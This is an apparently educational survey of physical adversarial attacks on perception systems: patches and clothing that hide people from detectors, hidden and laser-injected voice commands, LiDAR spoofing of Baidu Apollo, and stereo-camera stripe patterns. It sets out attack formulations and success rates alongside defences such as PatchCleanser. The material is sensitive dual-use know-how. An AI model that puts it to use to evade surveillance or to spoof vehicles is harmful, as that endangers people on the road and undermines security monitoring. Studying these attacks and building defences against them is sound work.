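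Brown and colleagues also stopped trying to hide the perturbation. Most defences at the time dealt with slight changes spread over the whole image, but an adversarial patch completely replaces one part of it. The researchers argued that attackers may not care about subtlety, because many systems run without anyone checking each input. People who do notice a colourful sticker may take it for art.

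### One patch for every scene

The attacker looks for the patch p that solves

maximise E[log P(y | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here y is the target label, x is a random photograph from a training set, l is a random place in it, and t is a random rotation and change of size. A transforms the patch and pastes it into the photograph. This is expectation over transformation, with the average also taken over many scenes. The background changes at every step, so the patch's effect can't depend on anything in it.

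Brown and colleagues think the attack exploits the way classifiers learn. A photograph may show several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so the classifier learns to go by the most salient item. The patch is more salient to the classifier than any real object. Suppose a picture of a banana gets a score of 8 for "banana" and 2 for "toaster", and a patch adds 10 to the toaster score. If these were the only two labels, softmax would give "toaster" a probability of 98%, even though the banana score is still 8.

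In the digital experiment, Brown and colleagues trained one patch on five ImageNet classifiers and tested it on the same five. For a black-box test, they trained a patch on four of the classifiers and tested it on the fifth. They used a picture of a real toaster as the control. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places in 400 test pictures. The patches worked far better than the toaster picture, and a patch disguised in tie-dye colours kept much of the effect. But a patch meant to work in any scene has to be much larger than a perturbation designed for a single picture.

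In the best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photo of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack, because VGG16 was one of the five classifiers used to design the patch. Brown and colleagues gave no success rate for printed patches. They also tried the patch on Demitasse, a phone app from another developer, where it had some effect only when it filled a large part of the image. They had not adjusted the colours for printing, which may partly explain the weak effect.

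### A board that hides its holder

Brown and colleagues expected toaster patches to affect detectors less, because a detector labels each object separately and so should report a toaster and still find everything else. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a different patch, which can lie anywhere in a picture and makes the detector miss all the objects in it. In digital tests, it cut a standard measure of YOLO's accuracy from 65.70% to 0.02%. Its designers meant it to hide every object, so Brown and colleagues may still be right about toaster patches.

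Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used a patch to hide people. People are a harder target than stop signs because their clothes, poses and surroundings vary so much. The team ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians and pasted the current patch onto the middle of each person it found, with random changes in angle, size and brightness. They then adjusted the patch to minimise

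α · NPS + β · TV + L_obj

The first two terms keep the colours printable and the pattern smooth, as in the eyeglass experiments. L_obj is the highest objectness score in the picture, where objectness is YOLO's estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object.

The team also tried lowering the score for "person", alone or multiplied by objectness, but the patch then tended to resemble something else that YOLO recognised, in one case a teddy bear. Lowering objectness alone worked best, and YOLO then found only 26.46% of the people it had found in the original photographs. It found 77.58% when the patch targeted only the "person" score, and 87.14% when the patch was random noise. Covering part of the body therefore accounts for about 13 percentage points of the loss, and the design of the best patch accounts for another 61.

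These figures come from digital tests. For the physical test, the team printed the patch on a board about 40 cm square and filmed people holding it in front of them. They reported that the patch worked quite well if the person held it in the right place, but they did not count successes. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. An intruder carrying a brightly coloured board would attract attention, and Thys and colleagues suggested printing the pattern on a T-shirt instead.

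### Modelling the folds in a shirt

A board stays flat, but a shirt creases differently with every step. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured this by printing a checkerboard on a shirt and filming people walking in it. Software located up to 128 corners of the squares in each frame. Comparing two frames showed how far each corner had moved, and a formula called a thin plate spline estimated the movement of the cloth in between:

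Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ · U(‖p − pᵢ‖),  with U(r) = r² log r

Δ(p) is the sideways movement of the point p, at position (x, y), and a second formula of the same form gives its vertical movement. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern, and the sum adds bends that depend on the distance from p to each corner pᵢ. The software sets the constants so that every corner lands where it appeared in the camera image. If a crease pulls one corner 10 pixels to the left while its neighbours stay still, the cloth between them moves by some intermediate amount, a change that shifting, stretching and slanting alone could not reproduce.

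At each step of the design, Xu and colleagues warped the pattern with one of these measured deformations and simulated changes in colour, light and blur. For YOLOv2, they then lowered the highest "person" probability in any box. They printed the result on a shirt and filmed it in 24 new videos of two or three people walking, only one of whom wore the shirt. Each frame counted as a trial. For comparison, they made one shirt without the fold model and another with Thys and colleagues' method:

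| Pattern | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, worn | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| No fold model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Fold model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Modelling the folds raised the worn shirt's success rate by about 20 points, but the rate was still 14–17 points lower than in digital tests. The attack worked well only when the camera was within 4 m and no more than 20 degrees to the side. Beyond 7 m, the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. The success rate against YOLOv2 fell to 32% when the wearer sat down, because sitting hid part of the shirt. In digital tests, patterns designed for one detector fooled the other in only 10–13% of frames.

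A 57% success rate also means YOLOv2 detected the wearer in 43% of frames, so an alarm triggered by a single detection would still usually go off.

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, got a similar result with sweatshirts. As with stop signs, the attack has to suppress every box that might reveal the target, so Wu and colleagues minimised a sum over all the boxes:

Σ max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)²

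Sᵢ is the score of box i, and a positive score means the detector detects an object there. Boxes with scores of 2, −0.5 and −3 contribute 9, 0.25 and 0. The attack therefore concentrates on the boxes most likely to reveal the person and does not act on those already well below the threshold.

The pattern designed for YOLOv2 cut its average precision on people from 63.6% to 10.7% in digital tests, while a plain grey patch cut it to 48.0%. Average precision combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. On sweatshirts, the pattern hid the wearer in about half of the roughly 40 photos taken of each shirt. It did not transfer well to other detectors.

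To find out what else weakened the patches, Wu and colleagues printed photographs of people as paper dolls, dressed them in paper patches and photographed them. The dolls had no fabric or body movement to distort the pattern, yet the patches worked only slightly better on them than on large posters. The team concluded that most of the loss in effectiveness came from the camera's limited resolution, image processing and compression.

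Modelling folds made their sweatshirts less effective. They suspected that the added distortions made the pattern too hard to optimise. Another possible reason is that they simulated random crumpling, while Xu and colleagues used folds measured on a moving person. Xu and colleagues also tested their design on people walking, which changes the folds constantly, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

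### Clothes that work from every side

A patch on the chest doesn't work when the wearer's back is to the camera. From an angle, the camera sees only part of the patch, and Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* that part of a patch has much less effect. Thys and colleagues' patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision to 0.352 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Hu's team covered a surface with copies of that patch and tested pieces cut from it at random, average precision was 0.827.

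They therefore designed a texture in which every piece is adversarial. The pattern's right edge continues into its left and its bottom into its top, so a tailor can repeat it over any length of cloth. At each step, the software cut out a piece at a random position, including across the joins, and improved the pattern based on how well that piece hid people. Random pieces of the finished texture lowered average precision to 0.362, almost as far as a complete patch from Thys and colleagues.

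Three people wore clothes made from the cloth and turned in a circle 2 m from a camera, indoors and outdoors. The team used 192 frames per garment and averaged the success rate over nine confidence thresholds. Against YOLOv2, the average was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt, compared with 9% for clothes in random colours. Larger garments show the camera more of the texture. The clothes worked less well from the side, where a person looks narrower.

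The texture was very conspicuous, and its success rates depend on a generous definition of success. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) pointed out that these tests usually count a person as hidden unless the detector's box reaches the standard overlap of 0.5 with the true box. A box slightly more than twice as large as the person therefore counts as a success for the attack, even though the person is inside it.

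Hu and colleagues retested the 2022 texture digitally on Faster R-CNN with stricter definitions, alongside a camouflage pattern of their own:

| Overlap at which a box counts as finding the person | 2022 texture, success rate | 2023 camouflage, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 99.52% |
| 0.3 | 87.05% | 99.40% |
| 0.1 | 21.73% | 99.21% |
| 0.01 | 1.44% | 95.18% |

The two look equally good at the usual threshold. But with the 2022 texture, Faster R-CNN nearly always drew a box that at least touched the person, and a guard who saw that box on a screen would probably look at what was in it.

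Hu and colleagues designed the camouflage using a 3D model of a clothed person, much as Athalye and colleagues had modelled their turtle. Cloth was harder to model because a shirt is cut from flat pieces, and two edges that meet at a seam may be far apart on the flat sheet. If the software warps that sheet to imitate movement, parts of the back can appear on the front. Hu and colleagues therefore made a second map of the shirt that keeps neighbouring points on the body next to each other. They warped the pattern on that map, then looked up the matching colours on the flat sheet. They also bent the 3D model with a thin plate spline.

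Modelling the folds raised the success rate against Faster R-CNN from 19.27% to 85.94% when people wore the clothes. Ordinary camouflage never worked. These figures use the stricter overlap threshold of 0.1, and the drop from 99.36% in digital tests to 85.94% is fairly small. The clothes also looked more normal. In a survey, 93 people rated the pattern's naturalness at 4.89 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.05 and 6.08 for two ordinary designs. Transfer between detectors was still uneven. In digital tests, the camouflage designed for Faster R-CNN worked 92% of the time on a closely related detector but only 23% of the time on YOLOv3.

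### Clothing attacks in 2026

In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) built camouflage from small tiles, optimising both the pattern on each tile and how the tiles were arranged. In digital tests on YOLOv5, it had a success rate of 97.5%, compared with 73.6% for the 2023 camouflage and 12.6% for Thys and colleagues' patch, which did about as well as random camouflage. The tests included views from all round the body, which a single patch was never designed for.

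When people wore the tiled clothes, the success rate was above 90% at most angles. In simulation, the rate still fell with distance, from 95.9% at 3 m to 60.8% at 9 m. The rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2% over the same range, so the adversarial design's advantage shrank from 79 points to 29. The patterns transferred to other detectors better than those in the early work. A pattern designed for YOLOv8 hid people from YOLO26, a detector released in 2026, in 63.2% of digital trials.

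Adding a thermal camera does not necessarily defeat adversarial clothing. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes that evaded several detectors that combine ordinary and thermal images, in tests with five volunteers. But *VFACamou* (2026), which concerns hiding people from drones, warns that lowering the detector's confidence in the label "person" may not be enough, because the detector can still draw an accurate box round the wearer, revealing that something is there.

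### Defences that look for a patch

Many defences try to find a patch and remove it. Some blur or mask areas with unusually busy detail, and others use a second network trained to recognise patches. Other defences limit how strongly any part of the image can affect the detector's internal calculations. These methods have done well in tests against patches of a standard size.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, showed how much those tests depended on patch size. They attacked a defence of the third kind with patches designed to beat it. The defence clearly helped at the standard size, but when they made the patch one and a half times as wide, the defended detector did no better than an undefended one facing the most effective patch.

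Clothes can carry a very large patch. Zhang and colleagues designed a shirt and a pair of trousers using three versions of Faster R-CNN, one undefended and two defended. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The attack's success rate was 96.09% against the undefended detector and at least 64.84% against each of nine defences, seven of which were not used in the design. The two defences that used a trained patch-finder did not change the success rate. These rates use an overlap threshold of 0.5, which favours the attack, so some people counted as hidden may have had a badly fitting box around them.

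The strongest defence was adversarial training, which adds altered pictures to the detector's training data. Clothes designed for the undefended detector evaded the defended one in only 5.47% of frames. The rate rose to 64.84% for the clothes designed to account for this defence, and to 76.56% for a set designed for it alone. A defence can therefore seem highly effective when it is tested only against attacks that don't account for it.

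### A guarantee from two rounds of masking

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the answer on certain pictures, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes one that works with any image classifier. The defence covers parts of the picture with blank masks and compares the resulting labels.

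The defender must first assume a maximum patch size. Suppose the picture is 224 × 224 pixels and the patch is at most 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the area. With six mask positions in each direction, neighbouring masks start 33 pixels apart, so each mask must be 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide to leave no gaps. At least one of the 36 overlapping masks will then completely cover the patch, wherever it is.

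The classifier then labels the picture 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the labels agree, the defence outputs that label. If they disagree, it checks the masks that gave a minority label, one at a time. It keeps the mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second one. If all the resulting labels match the minority label, the defence outputs that label. Otherwise it checks the next mask. If no minority label passes this check, it outputs the majority label.

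The guarantee applies to any picture that the classifier labels correctly under every possible pair of masks when no patch is present. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such a picture:

- At least one first mask covers the patch and gives the correct label. If all 36 labels agree, they must therefore agree on the correct one.
- Suppose a minority label is wrong. One of the second masks will cover the patch and give the correct label, so the second-round labels will disagree and the defence will discard the wrong one.
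- Suppose the correct label is in the minority. The mask that covers the patch will give the correct label with every second mask, so the defence will output it.
- If no minority label survives, the correct label must have been the majority.

With a vision transformer as the classifier, the defence correctly labelled 83.9% of clean ImageNet pictures, compared with 84.8% for the classifier alone. For 62.1% of pictures, Xiang and colleagues could prove that no square patch covering 2% of the image would make the defence give a wrong label, up from 26.0% for the best earlier certified defence. The other 22% or so of pictures that the defence labelled correctly when clean have no such guarantee, though an attack on them might still fail. The 62.1% figure is an estimate for pictures like those in the test set. Checking whether the guarantee holds for a particular picture requires its correct label,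 which a deployed system doesn't have.

The main drawback is that labelling is slow. One picture took about 672 milliseconds, in which time ordinary video shows roughly 20 frames. A faster setting with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but lowered the certified share to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some frames of a video, or using several processors to label the masked pictures at the same time.

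The guarantee also weakens as the attacker gets more freedom. The certified share fell to 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the image and to 20.5% for one covering a quarter of it. In a test on 500 images, replacing one 2% patch with two separate 1% patches lowered the share from 63.2% to 45.8%. If the real patch is larger than the defender assumed, the proof no longer applies.

PatchCleanser would be a plausible defence against Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker, at least when the sticker is small. Adversarial clothing is much harder to defend against, partly because it targets detectors and PatchCleanser protects only classifiers. Even a version adapted for detectors would need masks large enough to cover a shirt and trousers, and the detector would then have to recognise a person from little more than a head, hands and feet.

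## Attacks on speech recognition and distance sensors

In most of the attacks described so far, the camera recorded the scene accurately and the model misinterpreted the image. A stop sign with stickers on it still looks like a stop sign in a photo. Other attacks exploit the way a sensor turns sound, light or distance into data. They make that data false, so the system can make mistakes even if its model interprets the data correctly.

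A rough way to tell a weakness in the sensor from one in the model is to imagine giving the recorded data to a person. If the data would fool the person too, the weakness is probably in the sensor, and retraining the model may not fix it. If only the machine would be fooled, the weakness is in what the model has learned. This test works well for speech recognition, but attacks on distance sensors are harder to classify.

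### Commands that sound like noise

A speech recogniser typically cuts a recording into frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each to a short list of numbers, called features, that describe its main frequencies. A model then finds the speech sounds, and so the words, that best match the features. The features leave out much of what people use to understand speech.

In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues reduced a spoken command to its features and turned the features back into sound, which added noise. They adjusted the settings until Google's recogniser understood the result but they thought a person would not. This black-box attack needed only the recogniser's output.

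The researchers played the commands to two phones from about 3 m away in a conference room, over recorded background noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. They also paid online workers to transcribe the commands, with a bonus for each correct answer. The workers could replay the audio, but none heard both versions of the same command. Four of the researchers judged whether each transcription had the right meaning.

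| Command | Phones, normal version | Phones, hidden version | People, normal version | People, hidden version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Each figure for the phones comes from 40 trials. The most successful command, "OK Google", only wakes the phone, so an attacker would need a second command to do any harm. If the two succeed independently, waking the phone and turning on airplane mode would work about 43% of the time (0.95 × 0.45).

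The garbled version of "Call 911" failed as a hidden command because people understood it more often than the normal version. The researchers had thought it was unintelligible, which shows how hard it is to judge how clear a garbled phrase is when you already know what it says.

The phones recognised nothing from more than 3.5 m away. Journalists who played the published recordings from their laptops had limited success, according to Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017). The phone transcribed "What is my current location" as anything from "rate my current location" to "Frank Ocean".

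Carlini and colleagues' white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, was much harder for people to understand. A speech sound normally lasts about a dozen frames, but Sphinx can often recognise one from four. The team therefore generated very short sounds that matched Sphinx's model of each part of the command. Only one of 377 transcriptions had the right meaning, compared with 74% for normal speech. When the team placed a hidden command between two spoken ones, only 24% of workers tried to transcribe it, so most of them probably took it for noise. They could still hear it, though, and a sudden burst of noise might make someone look at their phone.

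### Adding a sentence to a recording

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, slightly changed an ordinary recording so that a recogniser would transcribe it as a different sentence. This is the closest audio equivalent of an altered photograph. They had full knowledge of the recogniser, Mozilla's version of the DeepSpeech neural network.

The attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves

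minimise |δ|² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t)  subject to  dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ

Here x is the recording, t is the sentence the attacker wants, ℓ is the loss for that sentence, and c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation quiet and making it succeed. The second part sets a limit, τ, on how loud the perturbation can be relative to the recording. Whenever the software finds a solution, it lowers τ and tries again.

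The loss depends on the probability of the whole sentence, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that produce it. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames a second and gives every letter, the space and a "blank" a probability in each frame. It then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks, in that order, so many sequences can produce the same text. Suppose a recording has two frames, each with a 60% probability of "a" and 30% of a blank. The sequences "a, a", "a, blank" and "blank, a" all produce the text "a", so its probability is 36% + 18% + 18% = 72%. The attack can increase this total without choosing in advance when each letter should occur.

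Carlini and Wagner tried ten random target sentences on each of 100 recordings, and counted an attack as a success only if the transcription matched the target exactly. Every attack succeeded on the digital files. On average, the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 3% as high. Some were only about 15 decibels quieter, with peaks about 18% as high, and a listener would probably notice those. The attack could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, or speech as silence.

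The one-step fast gradient sign method could cause errors but could not produce a chosen sentence. The loss fell at first and then levelled off because the network's response to sound was far from linear. Carlini and Wagner had to use thousands of small steps instead, which took about an hour per example.

The altered recordings stopped working when a speaker played them and a microphone recorded them. Random noise too weak to affect the transcription of normal speech could also restore the correct transcription. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that the attack was therefore a limited threat, but expected later work to overcome this limitation.

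### Echo as a change of viewpoint

In a room, some of the sound from a speaker travels straight to the microphone. The rest bounces off the walls and furniture and arrives later and usually fainter. The microphone records the sum of the direct sound and these echoes.

An echo that travels 3.43 m farther than the direct sound arrives 10 milliseconds later. A tone at 1,000 cycles a second completes exactly 10 cycles in that time, so the echo lines up with the direct sound and strengthens it. A tone at 1,050 cycles a second completes 10.5, so the echo partly cancels it. At 4,000 cycles a second, changing the echo's extra distance by about 4 cm can turn strengthening into cancellation.

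Echo is therefore a problem for audio attacks in much the same way that viewpoint is for images. Athalye and colleagues had to design one turtle for many camera angles, and an audio attacker has to design one recording for many rooms and positions. Expectation over transformation applies here too:

maximise E[log P(t | h ∗ (x + δ) + n)]

Here h is a random pattern of echoes, ∗ means adding those echoes to the sound, and n is background noise.

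Carlini and Wagner used the noise part of this approach. Their examples withstood added noise, but the perturbation had to be about 10 decibels louder, which made its peak amplitude three times as high. To survive MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 decibels louder.

In 2016, Carlini and colleagues made white-box commands that worked when played through a speaker, but they designed them for a single setting. The commands failed at first, partly because the computed sound contained spikes that a speaker could not reproduce. They penalised the spikes, then repeatedly played and recorded the sound while designing it, correcting for the difference between the computed sound and the recording. One command took 32 hours to make, and the Sphinx speech recogniser then recognised it in 82 of 100 plays from a speaker 0.5 m away in a quiet room. Because the command was tuned to that setting, the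 result is weak evidence that the same file would work elsewhere.

A 2018 attack called CommanderSong hid commands in songs and also worked over the air. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) points out that CommanderSong's designers had tested it only on music. Commands may be unusually easy to hide in music, since listeners expect a song to contain many sounds at once.

### Microphones that hear ultrasound and light

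Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, gave voice assistants commands that people could not hear at all. An ideal microphone produces a signal proportional to the sound that reaches it, but a real one distorts the sound slightly:

output = A · s + B · s²

Here s is the incoming sound, and A and B are constants. Squaring a sound multiplies its tones together, and a standard formula shows what happens when two tones a and b are multiplied:

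2 · cos(a) · cos(b) = cos(a − b) + cos(a + b)

When a microphone picks up two ultrasonic tones that differ by 1,000 cycles a second, it produces a new tone at 1,000 cycles a second, well within the range of speech. The device filters out the ultrasound but keeps the new tone. An attacker can encode a whole spoken command in ultrasound this way, and the microphone turns it back into speech.

A person who listened to the device's recording would hear the command, so the recogniser interprets its input correctly. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that the weakness is in the microphone. Siri accepted commands from up to 175 cm away on an iPhone 4s, but only from up to 7.5 cm on an iPhone 5s. The recogniser made some difference too, since on one iPhone SE the maximum distance was 30 cm for Siri and 16 cm for Google Chrome.

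The team tested 16 types of device and seven recognisers, mostly in a laboratory with ordinary background noise. A command counted only if the recogniser got every word right. Control commands worked on every device except an iPhone 6 Plus, where the attack could only wake Siri, from at most 2 cm away. The attack also reached the navigation system of an Audi from 10 cm. These are maximum distances and don't show how often an attacker would succeed on the first try.

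Siri was supposed to respond only to its owner's voice, but after researchers trained it on one synthetic voice, 35 of 89 other synthetic voices could also wake it.

A louder transmitter does not solve the range problem, because the attacker's speaker also distorts the ultrasound and makes the command audible. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) reports that a later team reached about 7.6 m by splitting the signal among 61 speakers.

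Software can help defend against inaudible voice commands, even though the weakness they exploit is in the hardware. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes EarArray, a defence that relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound as it travels. It detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy.

Sugawara and colleagues attacked from much farther away by using light. They found that the small microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to a laser whose brightness follows the waveform of a voice. To find out why, they opened a microphone and aimed the laser at its parts. Light produced a current in the microphone's chip, which stopped when they covered the chip with opaque resin. But light on the diaphragm, the thin sheet that normally moves with sound, still produced a signal, probably by making the diaphragm vibrate.

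The team tested 17 devices and counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised all of the test commands three times in a row. From 30 cm away, under ideal conditions, the attacks succeeded on all 17.

The team then aimed the laser by hand down a corridor. Two smart speakers accepted commands from 110 m, the full length available, with no more power than a legal laser pointer. Most of the devices did not respond at such low power even at close range, although the 110 m distance became the headline result. With a stronger laser, 11 devices responded from 50 m, the longest distance tested at that power, but phones and tablets responded from only 5–20 m.

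The attacker also needs a clear view of the microphone, though a closed window does not block the attack. Moving a smart speaker away from the window would prevent many attempts. Sugawara and colleagues showed that, because smart speakers accepted any voice by default, commands sent by light could open smart locks and garage doors, buy goods online, and unlock or start some cars linked to the owner's account. Phones checked who was speaking, so the tests on them used a recording of the voice the phone had learned.

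The team told Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Ford, Tesla and other companies before publishing the attack in November 2019. There is little public record of what they changed in response. Some microphone makers already covered their chips with opaque resin, but this was uncommon in smart speakers and would leave the diaphragm exposed.

### A false car made of laser echoes

LiDAR, a sensor used on many self-driving cars, measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their echoes. An echo from an object 5 m away returns after about 33 billionths of a second. Measuring in many directions produces a cloud of points that shows the shapes around the car. An attacker can add a point where there is no object by firing a laser at the sensor so that the light registers as an echo.

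Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether false points in a LiDAR's output could make a car detect an obstacle that wasn't there. Indoors, they could reliably add about 60 points, all within a narrow angle, to the output of a real LiDAR. They then inserted the points into road data that Baidu had recorded in California and ran the result through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system.

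The researchers first tested false points without trying to exploit the model. They replayed the points directly, moved them to 100 different angles around the car, and tried 100 random patterns of 160 points each. Apollo did not report an obstacle in any of these tests. A real car nearby can produce around a thousand points over a much wider angle, so the software did not recognize a small cluster as a car.

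The sensor attack therefore needed a model attack as well. Apollo divides the area around the car into a grid seen from above and summarises the points in each cell. A neural network then gives each cell two scores, one for whether it belongs to an object (objectness) and one for confidence in that object (positiveness). Cao and colleagues had full knowledge of this software and minimised

Σ (1 − positiveness × objectness) · M

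The sum covers all the cells, each weighted by M, which is largest near the place where the attacker wants the false obstacle. Before weighting, a cell contributes one minus the product of its two scores, so raising the scores from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.9 lowers its contribution from 0.94 to 0.28. The attacker could not place every point freely, so the software changed only the direction, distance and height of the whole cluster.

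Ordinary optimisation often got stuck because the loss jumped about with small changes but barely moved overall with larger ones. Starting the search from many positions raised the average success rate across attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, the rate was about 75%. Each trial used one of 300 frames from the same 30-second recording and succeeded if Apollo detected an obstacle 2–8 m ahead.

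One successful attack shows how a few false points could be enough to create an obstacle. The attacker added only 20, but the obstacle Apollo detected contained 283. Most of the others were ordinary reflections from the road, which Apollo grouped with the false points because its grid discarded much of the information about height. A person looking at the points would probably not have seen a car.

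In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a car stop from 43 km/h within a second and kept another from moving after a traffic light turned green. But the simulator did not model the car's physics, and most real cars can't brake that hard. Cao and colleagues did not test the attack on a road, where the attacker would have to keep a laser aimed at the sensor on a moving car. The simulation is good evidence that Apollo would command the car to brake if it received the false sensor points, but it doesn't show that an attacker could deliver them in traffic.

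Attacks soon stopped requiring white-box access. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a black-box attack that also created a false vehicle in front of the car. It also introduces a defence based on which objects should block the laser's view of others. The defence works with existing models without retraining.

Cao and colleagues suggested several changes, including removing road reflections before detection and checking the LiDAR data against cameras and radar. They also suggested making the timing of the laser pulses unpredictable so that an attacker would not know when to send a false echo. Neither Baidu nor any LiDAR manufacturer had announced these changes.

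### Stripes that confuse stereo cameras

A stereo camera estimates distance without sending out any light. It has two lenses side by side, and a nearby object shifts more between their pictures than a distant one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, gives the relationship as

z = b · f / d

Here z is the distance to the object, b is the distance between the lenses, f is the focal length in pixels, and d is the shift in pixels, called the disparity. To measure d, the software has to find the same spot in both pictures.

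Stripes make that difficult because each one looks like its neighbours. Suppose the lenses are 0.3 m apart, the focal length is 1,000 pixels, and a striped object is 10 m away. The correct shift is 0.3 × 1,000 / 10 = 30 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match just as well, but they would put the object at 15 m and 7.5 m.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* announced in September 2026 that researchers there and at two Japanese universities had found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Another vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The pattern did not have to resemble anything,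 unlike the projected images of people and signs that have fooled some cars.

The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site. The university's announcement gives no success rate or range, so it is unclear how often the pattern would work in traffic.

These stripes do not fit the distinction between sensor and model attacks very well. Each lens records them accurately, and the conventional algorithms have not learned anything that an attacker could exploit. The weakness is in matching the two pictures, which may not contain enough information to determine the distance. People's eyes have a similar problem with repeating wallpaper, which can seem to float in front of the wall. The team's leader, Sara Rampazzi, points out that an ordinary fence can have the same effect without any attacker.

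An attacker can still make the effect stronger by designing a pattern for a particular model. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeated textures that fooled stereo models digitally worked poorly when printed, but became much more effective when regular gaps separated them into stripes. The study optimised both the stripes and the texture within them, and the printed result also fooled a commercial Intel RealSense camera. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) likewise identified repetition as one of the three most important features of a successful pattern. In its physical test, a ground vehicle drove towards each printed patch and stopped 2 m away, taking about 144 pairs of pictures.

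Other attacks combine weaknesses in the camera and the software. *DoubleStar* (2022) used lens flare, the false spots that bright light creates inside a lens, together with errors in stereo matching. Many cameras record a picture row by row, and *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this to add stripes that people could not see. Better training might help against both attacks, but the camera would still record something that was not there.

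The Florida team's defences address the matching problem. For conventional algorithms, the team added software that recognises repeated patterns and keeps the system from choosing a wrong match. For AI models, it changed the models to respond differently to such patterns. Rampazzi argues that this is better than adding more difficult patterns to the training data, because a model trained that way would still have the weakness of the underlying method.

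## Tests on cars and driver-assistance systems

A car may still stop at a stop sign even if stickers hide the sign from its detector in most video frames. The car's other software combines detections over time and may check them against a map or another sensor before changing the speed or steering. An attack on the detector changes how the car drives only if the error persists through all of these steps, which differ between products.

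### From a camera frame to the brakes

A detector processes each frame separately, commonly about 20 times a second. A tracker then links the detections from successive frames. It usually starts following an object only after several consecutive detections and drops it after several consecutive misses. In a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, those thresholds were four detections and six misses for a tracker with settings from Baidu's Apollo. Another tracker in the study dropped an object only after 40 misses, or two seconds of video.

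Planning software chooses a path and speed based on the tracked objects and sometimes a map, and a controller turns that plan into steering and braking. The car also needs room to brake, about 20 m at 35 mph in the same study.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes a similar chain in a production car. In the 2018 version of Autopilot, one large neural network handled most of the camera tasks. Other programs tracked cars and lane markings, used these to map the surroundings, and passed the map to a controller. The researchers concluded that the car kept to its lane using only the markings its cameras detected, with no independent check.

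Sign readers often seem to lack such a check too. Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 13 car brands whose cars read signs and found that the websites and manuals of 12 mentioned only cameras. Many of these systems just display the sign to the driver, so an error matters less than in a system that controls the speed.

### Why a success rate per frame does not settle the outcome

Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 85% of frames, and the car's camera takes 20 frames while there is still time to stop. How often the car misses the sign depends on how its software combines the frames, and on whether the errors are independent:

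| The car registers the sign after | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if all 20 frames succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Any one detection | 4% | 85% |
| Four detections in a row | 99% | 85% |
| Detections in most frames | Over 99.9% | 85% |

The 4% is 0.85²⁰, the chance that the attack succeeds in every frame. Real errors fall between the two columns, because neighbouring frames look alike. If the 20 frames formed four groups of five, and every frame in a group gave the same result, a car that needed only one detection would miss the sign 0.85⁴ ≈ 52% of the time.

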